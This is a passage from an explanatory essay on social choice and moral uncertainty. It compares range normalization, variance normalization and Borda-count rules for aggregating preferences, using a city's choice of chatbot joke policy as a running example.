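2. *Invariance.* Suppose a is Ann's best option, c is her worst and b is in between, and nobody else minds which of the three they get. Then b is redundant, since some lottery between a and c is just as good for Ann and makes no difference to anyone else. If Ann changes her mind and b goes from 0.6 to 0.9, her weight must stay the same. By separability, it must also stay the same when other people do care about b. Changing one option at a time, while always keeping another at 1 and another at 0, can turn any set of preferences into any other. Ann's weight is therefore the same whatever she wants.
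3. *Anonymity.* The planner treats people symmetrically, so everyone's weight is equal.

The second axiom rules out the rival scales. When b goes from 0.6 to 0.9, Ann's best and worst scores stay the same, but the mean and variance of her scores change, so a rule that equalized either the mean or the variance would have to change her weight. Anyone who thinks the middle options are also evidence of how strongly Ann cares has a reason to reject this axiom.

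Börgers and Choo's proof also requires that no two people have identical preferences and that there are more than six times as many options as people. They find it reasonable to assume many options, because there are probably more possible income tax codes than citizens of the United States. But a city choosing among three chatbot policies for thousands of residents, many of whom agree exactly, meets neither condition. Börgers and Choo present their axioms as a possible description of how planners choose, without recommending them.

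*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) justifies range normalization with a single impartiality axiom. Karni and Weymark measure the strength of Ann's preference for x over y as the increase in the probability of her best outcome, at the expense of her worst, that she would value as much as getting x instead of y. Under their axiom, the planner must be indifferent between x and y if Ann and Bob disagree about them with equal strength and nobody else cares. If that strength is 0.2, moving from y to x adds 0.2 times Ann's weight to Harsanyi's sum and subtracts 0.2 times Bob's. The net change must be zero, so their weights are equal.

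This proof is short because the definition of strength already assumes that going from worst to best counts the same for everyone. Karni and Weymark call this assumption a normative judgment and cite Robbins in support. They accept that if well-being had an objective measure, their rule would most likely depart from it. Their theorem therefore won't persuade someone who doubts that everyone's range should count equally, but it shows that a planner who accepts that assumption and Harsanyi's premises has no weights left to choose.

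### Monsters and fanatics

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from every sacrifice people make for it than they lose. Someone who simply maximized total utility would have to give it everything. Range normalization prevents this because the monster's best outcome scores 1, like everyone else's. If its utilities are a million times larger than other people's, the rule divides them by a number a million times larger.

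In 2000, the philosopher Ted Lockhart, who wrote an early book on moral uncertainty, proposed the same rule for moral theories and called it the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In any situation, the best available action according to one theory counts as just as right as the best according to any other, and the same holds for the worst. If a theory ranks all the actions equally, they all count as maximally right on that theory.

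Lockhart's principle protects against fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence dominates a decision because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of someone who is 99.9999 percent sure of utilitarianism and has their remaining credence in a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If a life has the same value on both views, this person can almost never lie, even to save billions of people, because one millionth of 10¹⁰⁰ is 10⁹⁴. Under Lockhart's principle, both views have a range of 1 in a choice between lying and not lying, so the decision depends only on credence.

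### Comparison with other scales

Range normalization also ignores duplicated options. If the city lists its ban on jokes twice under different names, nobody's best or worst score changes. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this property *cloning*, which means that options that are equivalent on every utility function count as one. He considers a single agent that is unsure of its own utility function, which avoids the problem of threats and bargaining between people. Another property, *reflection*, means that if one utility function is the mirror image of another, so are their normalized scores. Armstrong also considers *weak* and *strong irrelevance* as partial substitutes for independence of irrelevant alternatives, which he couldn't include in full because it conflicts with another of his axioms.

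| What the rule makes equal | Reflection | Cloning | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Best minus mean (max-mean) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mean minus worst (mean-min) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Average difference between two options | yes | no | no | no |
| Variance | yes | no | yes | no |

Only range normalization has all four properties. But its advantage on cloning isn't decisive, because the other rules can give each option a weight and make duplicates share the weight of a single option. Someone then has to decide which options are duplicates and how to weight the rest.

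Critics of range normalization suggested the max-mean and mean-min rules to show that it was arbitrary. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why one shouldn't equalize the distance from the mean to the maximum. That distance does have a natural meaning, though, as the amount someone who didn't know their own preferences would gain by learning them and choosing the best option instead of choosing at random. Sen's alternative, which makes each person's scores add up to 1, is the same as mean-min if everyone has the same number of options.

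Max-mean and mean-min normalization both treat mirror-image views unequally. Suppose there are ten policies. Ann hates the tenth and is equally happy with the other nine, while Bob loves the tenth and is equally unhappy with the others. On a zero-one scale, Ann's mean is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1. Ann's best option is 0.1 above her mean, so max-mean multiplies her scores by 10. Bob's is 0.9 above his mean, so his scores are multiplied by about 1.1. Their views are exact opposites, yet Ann's opinion of the tenth policy counts nine times as much as Bob's. Under mean-min, Bob's counts nine times as much as Ann's. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both rules for this reason, since they see no case for treating rare disasters and rare triumphs differently. Range normalization gives Ann and Bob equal weight.

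### When two options set the whole scale

Range normalization does much worse when some people judge every option as either "wrong" or "fine" and others see many degrees. Suppose the city can set the chatbot's freedom to joke at any level from 0 to 10. Ninety residents want as much freedom as possible and value each step equally, so a step is worth 0.1 to each of them. Ten residents think levels 0 to 5 are fine and everything above is wrong. If the city has to choose between levels 5 and 6, moving to 6 would give the ninety 0.1 each, or 9 in total, but the ten would lose 1 each, or 10 in total, so the city stays at 5.

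The ten have less influence elsewhere, because they have none over choices between two levels on the same side of their line. If level 10 were available, the ninety would gain 45 by moving there from level 5, and the ten would still lose only 10. But this doesn't cancel out the ten's advantage. The average difference between two different levels picked at random is about 0.55 for someone who sorts and 0.4 for someone who sees degrees.

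The imbalance can be far greater between moral theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 1 percent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99 percent in a form of utilitarianism on which value ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

As a rough illustration, suppose a happy life counts as 1 and a life of agony as −1 on the utilitarian view. The whole range is then 20 billion. If Sophie can save four people who would live happy lives, lying is worth 4 divided by 20 billion, or 0.0000000002 on the normalized scale. On the absolutist view, lying takes her from the top of the scale to the bottom, a loss of 1. After we multiply by her credences, the case against lying is about 50 million times stronger than the case for it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that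 she still couldn't lie if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001 percent.

Range normalization limits how much a theory can have at stake in total, which prevents fanaticism in one case. But ordinary decisions involve only a tiny part of the utilitarian scale and often the whole of the absolutist one, so here the same rule produces fanaticism by giving absolutism too much weight.

Lockhart's own version of the rule gets this case right because it normalizes separately within each decision, whereas Cotton-Barratt and colleagues normalize over all the decisions Sophie might face. If her only options are to lie or not to lie, each theory has a range of 1, so she should lie, by 0.99 to 0.01. But under Lockhart's version, no decision can have higher stakes under one theory than under another, even though a lie may be minor to a utilitarian and grave to a follower of Kant.

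Normalizing within each decision can also lead to cycles. Suppose someone has equal credence in three theories, which rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. When only two options are available, each theory in effect has one vote, so the person should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to normalize across decisions, though they admit this is much harder because one rarely knows where an option falls among all possible options. They reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct and aren't offering a method for making it, but developers do need a method.

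Attitudes to risk can also distort the scale. Suppose incomes run from 0 to 100. Cautious Ann has a utility of √x/10 and risk-neutral Bob has x/100, so both scales run from 0 to 1. When both have less than 25, an extra dollar raises the total more if it goes to Ann, and when both have more than 25, it raises the total more if it goes to Bob. At 25, Ann scores 0.5 and Bob 0.25, so Ann counts as twice as well off as Bob on the same income because she dislikes risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber find this odd, since people usually think of risk aversion as a burden. They propose giving everyone the same utility at the poverty line and the same gain in utility from an extra dollar there.

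### Concerns that no decision can affect

A person's range may also depend on something that nobody can change. Suppose the 30 objectors care even more about whether there is life after death than about the chatbot. Their utilities for the three joke policies differ by at most 60, and life after death adds another 540. If the option set includes outcomes with and without an afterlife, their range grows from 60 to 600, and their influence over the chatbot falls to a tenth. Gentle jokes now score 52.5 from the supporters and 2.5 from the objectors, totaling 55. Allowing any jokes still scores 70, so it now beats the gentle jokes that the objectors could accept, even though they care about the jokes as much as before.

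These residents do care little about the jokes relative to their other concerns, as a defender might reply, but that doesn't show that they care less about the jokes than the supporters do. The rule takes influence away from people who have some overwhelming concern, however strongly they feel about everything else. Hausman raised a similar objection involving people who are good at imagining bliss.

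The obvious solution is to normalize only over the policies that the city could adopt. Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that, besides independence, Arrow assumed that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on which others are feasible. If we relax this second assumption and keep independence, then adding rationality, unanimity and anonymity gives us range normalization over the feasible options. If we relax independence instead, we get range normalization over all possible options. Both theorems require slightly more than two possible options per person.

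Normalizing over feasible options alone can let small gains for several people outweigh a disaster for one. Peitler and Schlag adapt an example about five kindergarten children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a painful illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only two options, each child's better option scores 1 and their worse option scores 0, so x wins by four to one. The result changes if the range also includes possible options in which one of the other children dies instead. If the extra toy is worth a thousandth of the distance between a child's death and their best outcome, choosing x over y raises the four children's combined score by 0.004 and lowers the fifth's by nearly 1, so y wins easily.

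R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made a similar objection in 1957 using gambles for one dollar. If these gambles are the only options, range normalization counts winning the dollar as much for a rich person as for a poor one. According to Fleurbaey and Zuber, defenders such as John Isbell and Uzi Segal argued that the method is fair, not that it accurately compares how strongly people care. The fairness argument is reasonable when people have similar amounts at stake, but it is hard to see why the method would be fair to the sick child.

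Developers could take a middle course and count only what Peitler and Schlag call possible options, meaning those that could be feasible in some other situation. This includes the illness but excludes the afterlife, which no choice could affect. But if a resident's child has a disease that nobody can cure yet, a cure could be feasible in another situation. Including it would reduce that parent's influence over the chatbot, just as including the afterlife reduced the objectors' influence.

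*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) makes a narrower change. It sets each person's scale using only the Pareto frontier, the options that can't be improved on for one person without making someone else worse off. A policy that everyone detests then can't set anyone's zero. But a new policy that became one resident's favorite by a wide margin would be on the frontier and would stretch that resident's scale. Karni and Weymark concede that relative utilitarianism has this problem too.

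## Variance normalization, which gives everyone the same spread

Range normalization takes its scale from only two of a person's scores, the highest and the lowest. Variance normalization uses all of them. The variance is the average squared distance of a person's scores from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. For a person with utility function u, the new score of an option x is

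(u(x) − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation cover every option in the option set. As with range normalization, replacing u with a·u + b makes no difference, and someone who is indifferent between all the options simply scores 0 everywhere. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect which option wins, so the division does all the work.

Suppose Ann scores four policies 0, 0, 1, 1 and Bob scores them 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. Both means are 0.5. Each of Ann's scores is 0.5 away from her mean, so her standard deviation is 0.50. Two of Bob's scores equal his mean, so his variance is (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125 and his standard deviation is 0.354. After dividing each person's scores by their standard deviation, the gap between best and worst is 2.00 for Ann and 2.83 for Bob. Range normalization would have made the two gaps equal.

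Variance normalization reduces the advantage of people who sort everything into "fine" and "wrong". In the earlier example with eleven levels of freedom to joke, ten residents objected to everything above level 5, while ninety valued each step equally. The ten could block a move to level 6 by 10 points to 9. With variance normalization over the eleven levels, the ninety gain 0.316 each, or 28.5 in total, and the ten lose 2.01 each, or 20.1 in total, so the move goes ahead.

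Statisticians call the new numbers z-scores and use them to compare quantities in different units. Wolfert (2026), in *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, applies them to engineering projects where several parties want different things from a design. Wolfert argues that z-scores give the parties' preferences a common unit and that a shared range of 0 to 100 doesn't. But matching standard deviations doesn't seem to show that two people care equally any more than matching endpoints does, so variance normalization needs a different justification.

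### Equal say

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* bases variance normalization on the principle of equal say. If someone has equal credence in two moral theories, the theories should in some sense have equal influence over that person's decisions. Applied to people, the principle gives equally weighted residents equal influence over the chatbot.

The principle is meant to prevent the choice of unit from determining in advance which theory wins. With raw figures, total utilitarianism wins almost every dispute with average utilitarianism about population. If we instead assume that the two agree about the stakes in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, average utilitarianism wins almost every dispute.

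One objection is that we owe fairness to people, not theories, so if a theory implies that little is at stake, we should represent it that way. This objection is weaker when the scores belong to residents, who can complain of unfair treatment. But a resident who cares a great deal may also think it unfair to get no more say than a neighbor who hardly cares.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend variance normalization only for theories that can't be compared, and they argue that no rule of this kind describes how theories really compare. Their arguments are easy to adapt to people. Suppose Ann assigns a value of 0 to a world with no people or animals, 100 to a world with 100 people, and 100 to a world with the same people and 800 animals, because she doesn't care about animals. If she then comes to care about animals too, and raises the value of the last world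 to 500, the normalized gap between the first two worlds falls from 2.12 to 0.46, even though she cares about people exactly as much as before.

In another of their cases, a man loses his values one by one, starting with art and ending with his own happiness. Less and less seems to be at stake for him. But under variance normalization, each loss makes his remaining values count for more, until he loses the last one and his influence suddenly drops to zero. The rule also gives a resident who barely cares about any of the chatbot policies as much say as one who cares desperately. Someone who thinks there are facts about how strongly people care can therefore defend the rule only as a fair procedure that ignores some of those facts.

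### Distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make the vague idea of equal say precise in two ways. One is to measure a person's say by how far their normalized scores are from indifference, since a completely indifferent person has no influence on which option wins.

With two options, we can plot each person's scores as a point on a graph. The indifferent views, such as (0, 0) and (1, 1), form a diagonal line. Rescaling a person's scores moves their point toward or away from this line, and equal say means that everyone's point is the same distance from it. With n options, the graph has n dimensions, but the procedure is the same.

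Everything now depends on how we measure distance.

- *Euclidean distance* is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The nearest indifferent view gives every option the person's mean score, so equal distance means equal variance.
- *Summed absolute distance* adds up the differences without squaring them. The nearest indifferent view gives every option the median score, so equal distance means an equal average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this rule MADAM, for mean absolute deviation around the median.
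- *Maximum distance* counts only the largest difference. The nearest indifferent view is halfway between the best and worst scores, so equal distance means equal range.

The paper's appendix mistakenly equates the standard deviation of a person's scores with their Euclidean distance from the nearest indifferent view. The distance is actually √n times the standard deviation, where n is the number of options. For someone who scores two options 3 and 4, the standard deviation is 0.5, while the distance to (3.5, 3.5) is about 0.71. The error makes no difference when everyone scores the same number of options, because √n is then the same for everyone. It would matter if we tried to equalize distances across people who scored different numbers of options.

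Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that Euclidean distance isn't obviously the right choice and that this argument alone doesn't establish variance normalization. In favor of Euclidean distance, they point out that Euclidean space treats all directions alike. That property is useful for physical space, but its relevance to influence is unclear. We do want a rule to give the same result when someone renames or reorders the options, but all three distances ensure that.

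They also say that someone who gives one option a score of 1 and the rest 0 would have more say if they raised that score or gave a second option a 1. With four options, giving a second option a 1 raises the standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.50 and doubles the average distance from the median from 0.25 to 0.50, but the range stays at 1. This counts against using the range but doesn't help us choose between the standard deviation and the average distance from the median.

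That choice can matter a lot, because squaring gives great weight to rare extremes. In the earlier example, Sophie can save four people by lying but has 1 percent credence in a theory that forbids it. Suppose that half of all options involve lying, and that one option in a billion is at an end of the utilitarian scale, ten billion lives from the median, while the rest are on average 10 lives from the median.

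The rare extremes then push the utilitarian standard deviation up to about 316,000 lives, so saving four people is worth only 0.000013 of the new units, while a lie costs 2 units on the other theory. After we multiply by the credences, the case against lying is about 1,600 times stronger than the case for it. That is far less than the 50 million under range normalization, but Sophie still shouldn't lie. With MADAM, the same extremes add only 10 lives to the average distance, for a total of 20. Saving four people is now worth 0.2, and Sophie should lie, by about ten to one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are right that variance normalization improves on range normalization in cases like hers, but the improvement may not change the verdict.

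### The chance of changing the outcome

Their other argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election if every combination of the other votes is equally likely. They ask what happens when we add a tiny amount of weight to one view while knowing nothing about the others.

Suppose everyone else's scores put policy Y ahead of policy X by some small, unknown margin, and Ann prefers X. Adding her scores with weight p reverses the result if the margin is less than about p times the gap between her normalized scores for the two policies. A margin that small is twice as likely if her gap is 2 as if it is 1. Over all pairs of options, her chance of being decisive is therefore proportional to the average gap between her scores for two options drawn at random. To give everyone the same chance, we have to equalize that average. The rule that does this is called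 mean absolute difference, or MD.

But deciding whether someone gets a pinprick matters less than deciding whether a million people die. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to multiply the chance of being decisive by the amount gained. If Ann's gap is 2 and Bob's is 1, she is twice as likely to change the result and gains twice as much when she does, so her expected gain is four times his. Expected gain depends on the average squared difference, which is always twice the variance, so equalizing expected gains leads back to variance normalization.

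| What the rule makes equal | Argument for it | Ann's spread | Bob's spread | Bob's best-to-worst gap, with Ann's set at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the range | Maximum distance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute difference | Chance of being decisive | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| Standard deviation | Euclidean distance; expected gain | 0.50 | 0.354 | 1.41 |
| Average distance from the median | Summed absolute distance | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

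The table uses Ann's scores of 0, 0, 1, 1 and Bob's of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. Only the standard deviation is supported by both arguments, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it also follows from the most natural version of each. They tentatively conclude that variance normalization is the best rule of its kind. Someone who thinks equal power means an equal chance of deciding the outcome, as people usually assume about elections, would choose MD instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that people who study elections leave out how much each voter gains only because ballots don't show how strongly voters care.

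People have no common unit for measuring gains, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require gains to be measured on the same scale that decides between the options. This requirement picks out a single rule, but the rule equalizes only the normalized gains. If Ann in fact cares five times as much as Bob, she gets five times as much out of an equal say. The argument therefore gives no evidence about who cares more.

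Variance normalization also assumes that we know almost nothing about everyone else. Every option must be equally likely to win, and an option's chance of being on the list mustn't depend on which other options are there. In a real city, we often know that some options have no chance of winning. In the earlier example, the 70 supporters score any jokes 6, gentle jokes 5 and no jokes 2, while the 30 objectors score them 20, 70 and 80. Variance normalization picks gentle jokes, as range normalization did. If we moved from gentle jokes to any jokes, the supporters would gain 41 units in total and the objectors would lose 57.

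Suppose there is also a policy under which the chatbot mocks believers. The supporters like it no better than a ban and score it 2, while the objectors score it −430. Nobody wants this policy, but including it makes the objectors' standard deviation eight times as large. The supporters now gain 39 units from a move to any jokes, and the objectors lose only 7. The objectors still have equal say on average over all pairs of policies, but most of it goes to opposing a policy that was never going to be chosen.

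### One decision or all of them

So far we have normalized over the options in a single decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, following Amartya Sen, call this the narrow form of a rule. The broad form gives each person one scale for all the decisions they might face. For variance, this means giving everyone the same average variance across those decisions, weighted by how likely each decision is.

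The broad form gives people more influence where they have more at stake. Suppose the city will settle ten yes-or-no questions about its chatbot. The 70 supporters care equally about all ten, while the 30 objectors care five times as much about religious jokes as about each of the others. In the narrow form, each question has only two options, so the majority wins each one and the jokes stay. In the broad form, if each supporter has a gap of 1 on every question, each objector has a gap of 2.71 on the jokes and 0.54 on everything else. The objectors' total on the jokes is 81, against 70 for the supporters, so the ban wins. In exchange, the objectors have less influence on the other nine questions.

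The result depends on which questions we include. If the city had counted five questions instead of ten, each objector's gap on the jokes would be 2.08. Their total would be 62, and the jokes would stay.

The narrow form can also lead to cycles, as the narrow form of Lockhart's principle can. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that every narrow rule of this type has the same problem, because with two options it can reflect only which one a person prefers.

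Removing an option can change the winner too. Suppose 40 residents rank three policies C, B, A, 30 rank them A, C, B, and 30 rank them B, A, C. If each resident's preferences are evenly spaced, we can score their options 2, 1 and 0, which gives every resident the same variance. C wins with 110 points, against 100 for B and 90 for A. But if B is removed, A beats C by 60 to 40. This violates what MacAskill and colleagues call contraction consistency, the requirement that removing options that weren't chosen shouldn't change the choice.

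MacAskill and Toby Ord, who also worked on the paper with Cotton-Barratt, still favor the narrow form in the book, though without much confidence. They give more weight to the difficulty of placing an option among all conceivable ones, which makes the broad form almost unusable. They also dismiss a common argument for contraction consistency, that without it voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, because theories can't misreport anything. But residents can misreport their preferences, and they can also campaign to keep B off the list, so this part of the defense doesn't apply to people.

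Gustafsson (2022) makes a more serious objection to the narrow form in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. Suppose you have equal credence in two theories and are about to hear an argument that will raise your credence in one of them to 0.6. If it favors the first theory, you will choose between a risky option, worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. If it favors the second theory, you will face the same choice with the theories swapped. Under narrow normalization, you should follow the theory with more credence and take the risky option in both cases. But if the first theory is true, the argument has a 0.6 chance of favoring it, so the expected value of this plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while the safe option is worth 4. The same calculation holds for the second theory, so the recommended plan is worse on both theories than always taking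 the safe option.

Something similar can happen when nobody is morally uncertain. Suppose a city has three groups of equal size and votes on three proposals, each of which gives two groups 1 unit and takes 3 from the remaining group, a different one each time. Under narrow normalization, each proposal passes by two to one. Each group gains 2 and loses 3, so everybody ends up worse off than if the city had rejected all three. We don't need to compare the groups' units to see this. Under broad normalization, each proposal fails by 3 to 2. Gustafsson points out that any exchange rate between theories avoids the problem, even an arbitrary one, as long as we never change it.

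### Duplicates and the weight of an option

Variance depends on how many options have each score, so the result can change with how we divide up the options. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with two views of four options.

| | A | B | C | D | Variance | Variance after splitting D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 54 | 59.2 |
| View 2 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 22 | 54 | 66.2 |

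The variances start out equal. Then someone lists two ways of doing D as separate options, though everyone considers them equally good. Both variances rise, but View 2's rises more, so View 2 loses influence. This can change the winner. If 39 residents hold View 1 and 61 hold View 2, D beats A by 1,342 points to 1,312 before the split. After we split D and normalize again, A beats both versions of D by 32.7 to 31.4.

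To solve this problem, MacAskill and colleagues propose a measure over options, which assigns the options weights that add up to 1. The mean and variance then become weighted averages. If each of the four options has a weight of ¼, the two versions of D share D's weight and get, say, ⅛ each. Both variances stay at 54, and D still wins. A measure can also help with theories that have no best or worst option, such as total utilitarianism, on which adding happy people always makes things better. Such a theory has no range, but it has a variance if the weights shrink fast enough as the values become more extreme.

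Gustafsson replies that this deals with splitting an option but not with adding one. If a new option becomes available that everyone values exactly as much as D, it adds its own weight. In the narrow form, D and its duplicate then have a larger share of the total weight than D had alone, and the variances change again. He also reports Marcus Pivato's complaint that the measure is ad hoc, because its proponents introduce it to make their theory work and don't otherwise justify it.

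It also isn't obvious where the weights should come from. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities they would assign before seeing any evidence. If the weights came from current beliefs, the scales would shift whenever the decision-maker learned something. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on the priors they had in the past. Another difficulty is that different people have different priors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that anyone who combines the preferences of people with different beliefs already has to settle on one set of probabilities.

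In practice, the developers of the city's chatbot would have to choose the weights themselves. With equal weights on the original three policies, gentle jokes beat any jokes, because moving from gentle jokes to any jokes would give the supporters 41 units and take 57 from the objectors. Suppose the developers decide that a complete ban is unlikely and give it a weight of 10 percent, with 45 percent for each of the others. The ban is the one policy the supporters strongly dislike, so their scores now vary much less, and normalization enlarges the differences between them. The same move now gives the supporters 61 units while the objectors lose 58, so the city allows any jokes.

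## Rank-based rules, which keep the order and discard the strength

Range and variance normalization both need each person to give every option a number. Many people can't do this, but they can usually say which of two options they prefer. Rank-based rules use only those preferences. The best known is the Borda count, in which an option earns one point from each person for every option that person ranks below it. The option with the most points wins.

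In the city's choice between three chatbot policies, each of the 70 supporters gives 2 points to any jokes, 1 to gentle jokes and 0 to a ban. Each of the 30 objectors does the reverse. The any-jokes policy wins with 140 points, against 100 for gentle jokes and 60 for the ban. Gentle jokes won under both range and variance normalization because supporters find that policy only slightly worse than any jokes and objectors find it much better, but the rankings don't show the size of these differences.

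The Borda count is itself a normalization. It replaces a supporter's utilities of 6, 5 and 2 with 2, 1 and 0, and an objector's 20, 70 and 80 with 0, 1 and 2. Everyone who ranks the same options without ties then has the same range, variance and average distance from the median. People have equal say on all of those measures, but only because the count gives everyone the same set of evenly spaced points. Gerasimou (2026) points out in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities* that reading the points as strengths requires assuming that each person cares equally about any two gaps that span the same number of places.

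### Moral theories that only rank

William MacAskill proposed the Borda count in 2016 for moral theories that rank options without specifying how much better one is than another. On MacAskill and colleagues' reading, Kant's ethics ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. The lottery method can't measure the gaps, because the theory violates the axioms the method requires. Expected choice-worthiness is therefore undefined for anyone who has some credence in the theory.

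One alternative is to follow the theory with the highest credence. MacAskill and colleagues argue against this with the case of Julia, a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She can convict, call a retrial or acquit.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | retrial, acquit, convict |
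| Deontology | 31% | acquit, retrial, convict |

Her favorite theory ranks conviction first, although she is 65 percent confident in theories that rank it last. If we multiply each theory's points by her credence in it and add the results, the retrial gets 134, acquittal 96 and conviction 70.

A retrial also beats each alternative head-to-head, so this case doesn't favor the Borda count over rules that always elect such an option whenever one exists. MacAskill and colleagues reject those rules because, under any of them, becoming more confident in a theory can lead to a choice that the theory ranks lower. The Borda count and other rules that award points by position avoid this problem. Among these, only the Borda count produces a complete tie whenever opinion is evenly split on every pair of options.

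That last property is debatable. If half of someone's credence favors the order A, B, C and half favors C, B, A, the Borda count treats all three options as equal, though B might seem a sensible compromise. MacAskill and colleagues reply that preferring B would be like being averse to risk, and they assume risk neutrality elsewhere.

They don't recommend the Borda count for theories that do have strengths. Suppose two equally likely theories score three options as follows.

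| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Theory 2 | 0 | 90 | 100 |

B is nearly the best option on both theories, but the Borda count produces a three-way tie. With range normalization, B wins with an average score of 0.9, against 0.5 for each of the others. Like these theories and unlike Kant's, most residents have strengths of preference, since they can say which gamble they would take. A developer who uses the Borda count for them needs a different reason, such as being unable to measure those strengths well.

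### Adding options that nobody wants

An option earns points by ranking above others, so its score depends on how many others are on the list. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone flicks a switch, which kills one person, or pushes a large man onto the track. They score each option by the number of options below it minus the number above it, which handles ties better.

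With 40 percent credence in utilitarianism and 30 percent in each of two Kantian theories, flicking the switch scores 50, doing nothing 40 and pushing the man −90. If the switch can go left or right with the same effect, each way of flicking it still scores 50, but doing nothing rises to 60 and wins. Both Kantian theories rank doing nothing first, so the extra option adds more to its score under those theories than it subtracts under utilitarianism.

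The options don't have to be exact duplicates. Suppose someone adds two slightly worse versions of the gentle-jokes policy to the city's list, and every resident ranks them just below the original. The gentle-jokes policy now beats the any-jokes policy by 300 points to 280. If they instead add three slightly worse versions of the ban, the ban wins with 360 points, against 350 for the any-jokes policy. Whoever writes the list can make any of the three policies win without changing anyone's mind.

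MacAskill and colleagues again propose letting duplicates share one option's weight. An option's score is then the total weight of the options ranked below it minus the total weight of those ranked above it, so flicking the switch wins however many ways there are to do it. But the slightly worse bans are different policies, and someone has to decide whether they share the ban's weight. Gustafsson's objection to normalizing one decision at a time also applies to the Borda count.

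### How much a ranking can hide

Computer scientists use distortion, which Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced in 2006, to measure how much rank-based rules can lose. It is based on the ratio of the highest total utility that any option achieves to the total utility of the option the rule picks. A rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all possible rankings and all utilities consistent with them. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always picks an option with the highest total utility.

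Most of this research assumes that each person's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1. In *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues start with two options, a and b, and a population split evenly between them. Suppose the rule picks a. The half who prefer a may be almost indifferent, with a utility of about ½ for each option, while the other half have 0 for a and 1 for b. The average utility is then about ¼ for a and ¾ for b, so b is about three times as good as the option the rule picked. The rankings would have been the same if a had been far better.

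The problem grows with the number of options. Suppose 80 residents rank ten policies. Eight of the policies are each the first choice of ten residents. The other two, P and Q, are compromises, and each is the second choice of 40 residents. Say the rule picks policy 1, whose ten fans rank P second. The following utilities fit the rankings:

- The ten fans of policy 1 hardly care and give every policy 0.1.
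- The other 30 residents who rank P second give their first choice 1 and everything else 0.
- The 40 residents who rank Q second give ½ to their first choice and ½ to Q.

Policy 1 has a total utility of 1, and Q has 21. P's total is also 1, so picking it would have been just as bad. Whatever a rule picks, we can assign utilities in this way so that its choice does badly.

Anshelevich and colleagues show that with m options, every deterministic rule has a distortion at least on the order of m². Plurality, which picks the option with the most first places, matches that bound. Its winner is the first choice of at least 1/m of the people. Each of them gives it a utility of at least 1/m, because each person's utilities add up to 1 and they rate no other option higher. The winner's average utility is at least 1/m², and no option can average more than 1, so plurality's distortion is at most m².

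A rule that draws the winner by lot can do much better on average. Drawing one of the ten policies at random gives an expected total of 8, so the loss in the example falls from a factor of 21 to about 2.6. The best possible lottery rules have a distortion on the order of √m. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) gives the exact figure for two options as 1.5. The improvement comes from spreading the risk, since the lottery uses no more information about strength of preference than the other rules do.

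The Borda count's distortion has no upper limit. Suppose three equal-sized groups each have a different first choice among four policies, and all rank the fourth policy second. If their lower rankings balance out, the fourth policy wins with 2 points per person, against 1⅓ for each of the others. But if everyone cares only about their first choice, the winner has a total utility of 0.

Rank-based rules do much better in the average case. *Optimal Voting* (2026) reports that if people's utilities are independent and uniformly distributed over an interval, the Borda count maximizes total utility as the number of voters grows. Borda assigns evenly spaced scores, which under these assumptions are the best guess at the utilities behind a ranking. For example, three random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted from highest to lowest, average 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. But evenly spaced scores are a poor guess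 for people like the objectors, whose scores are 20, 70 and 80.

### A loss on somebody's scale

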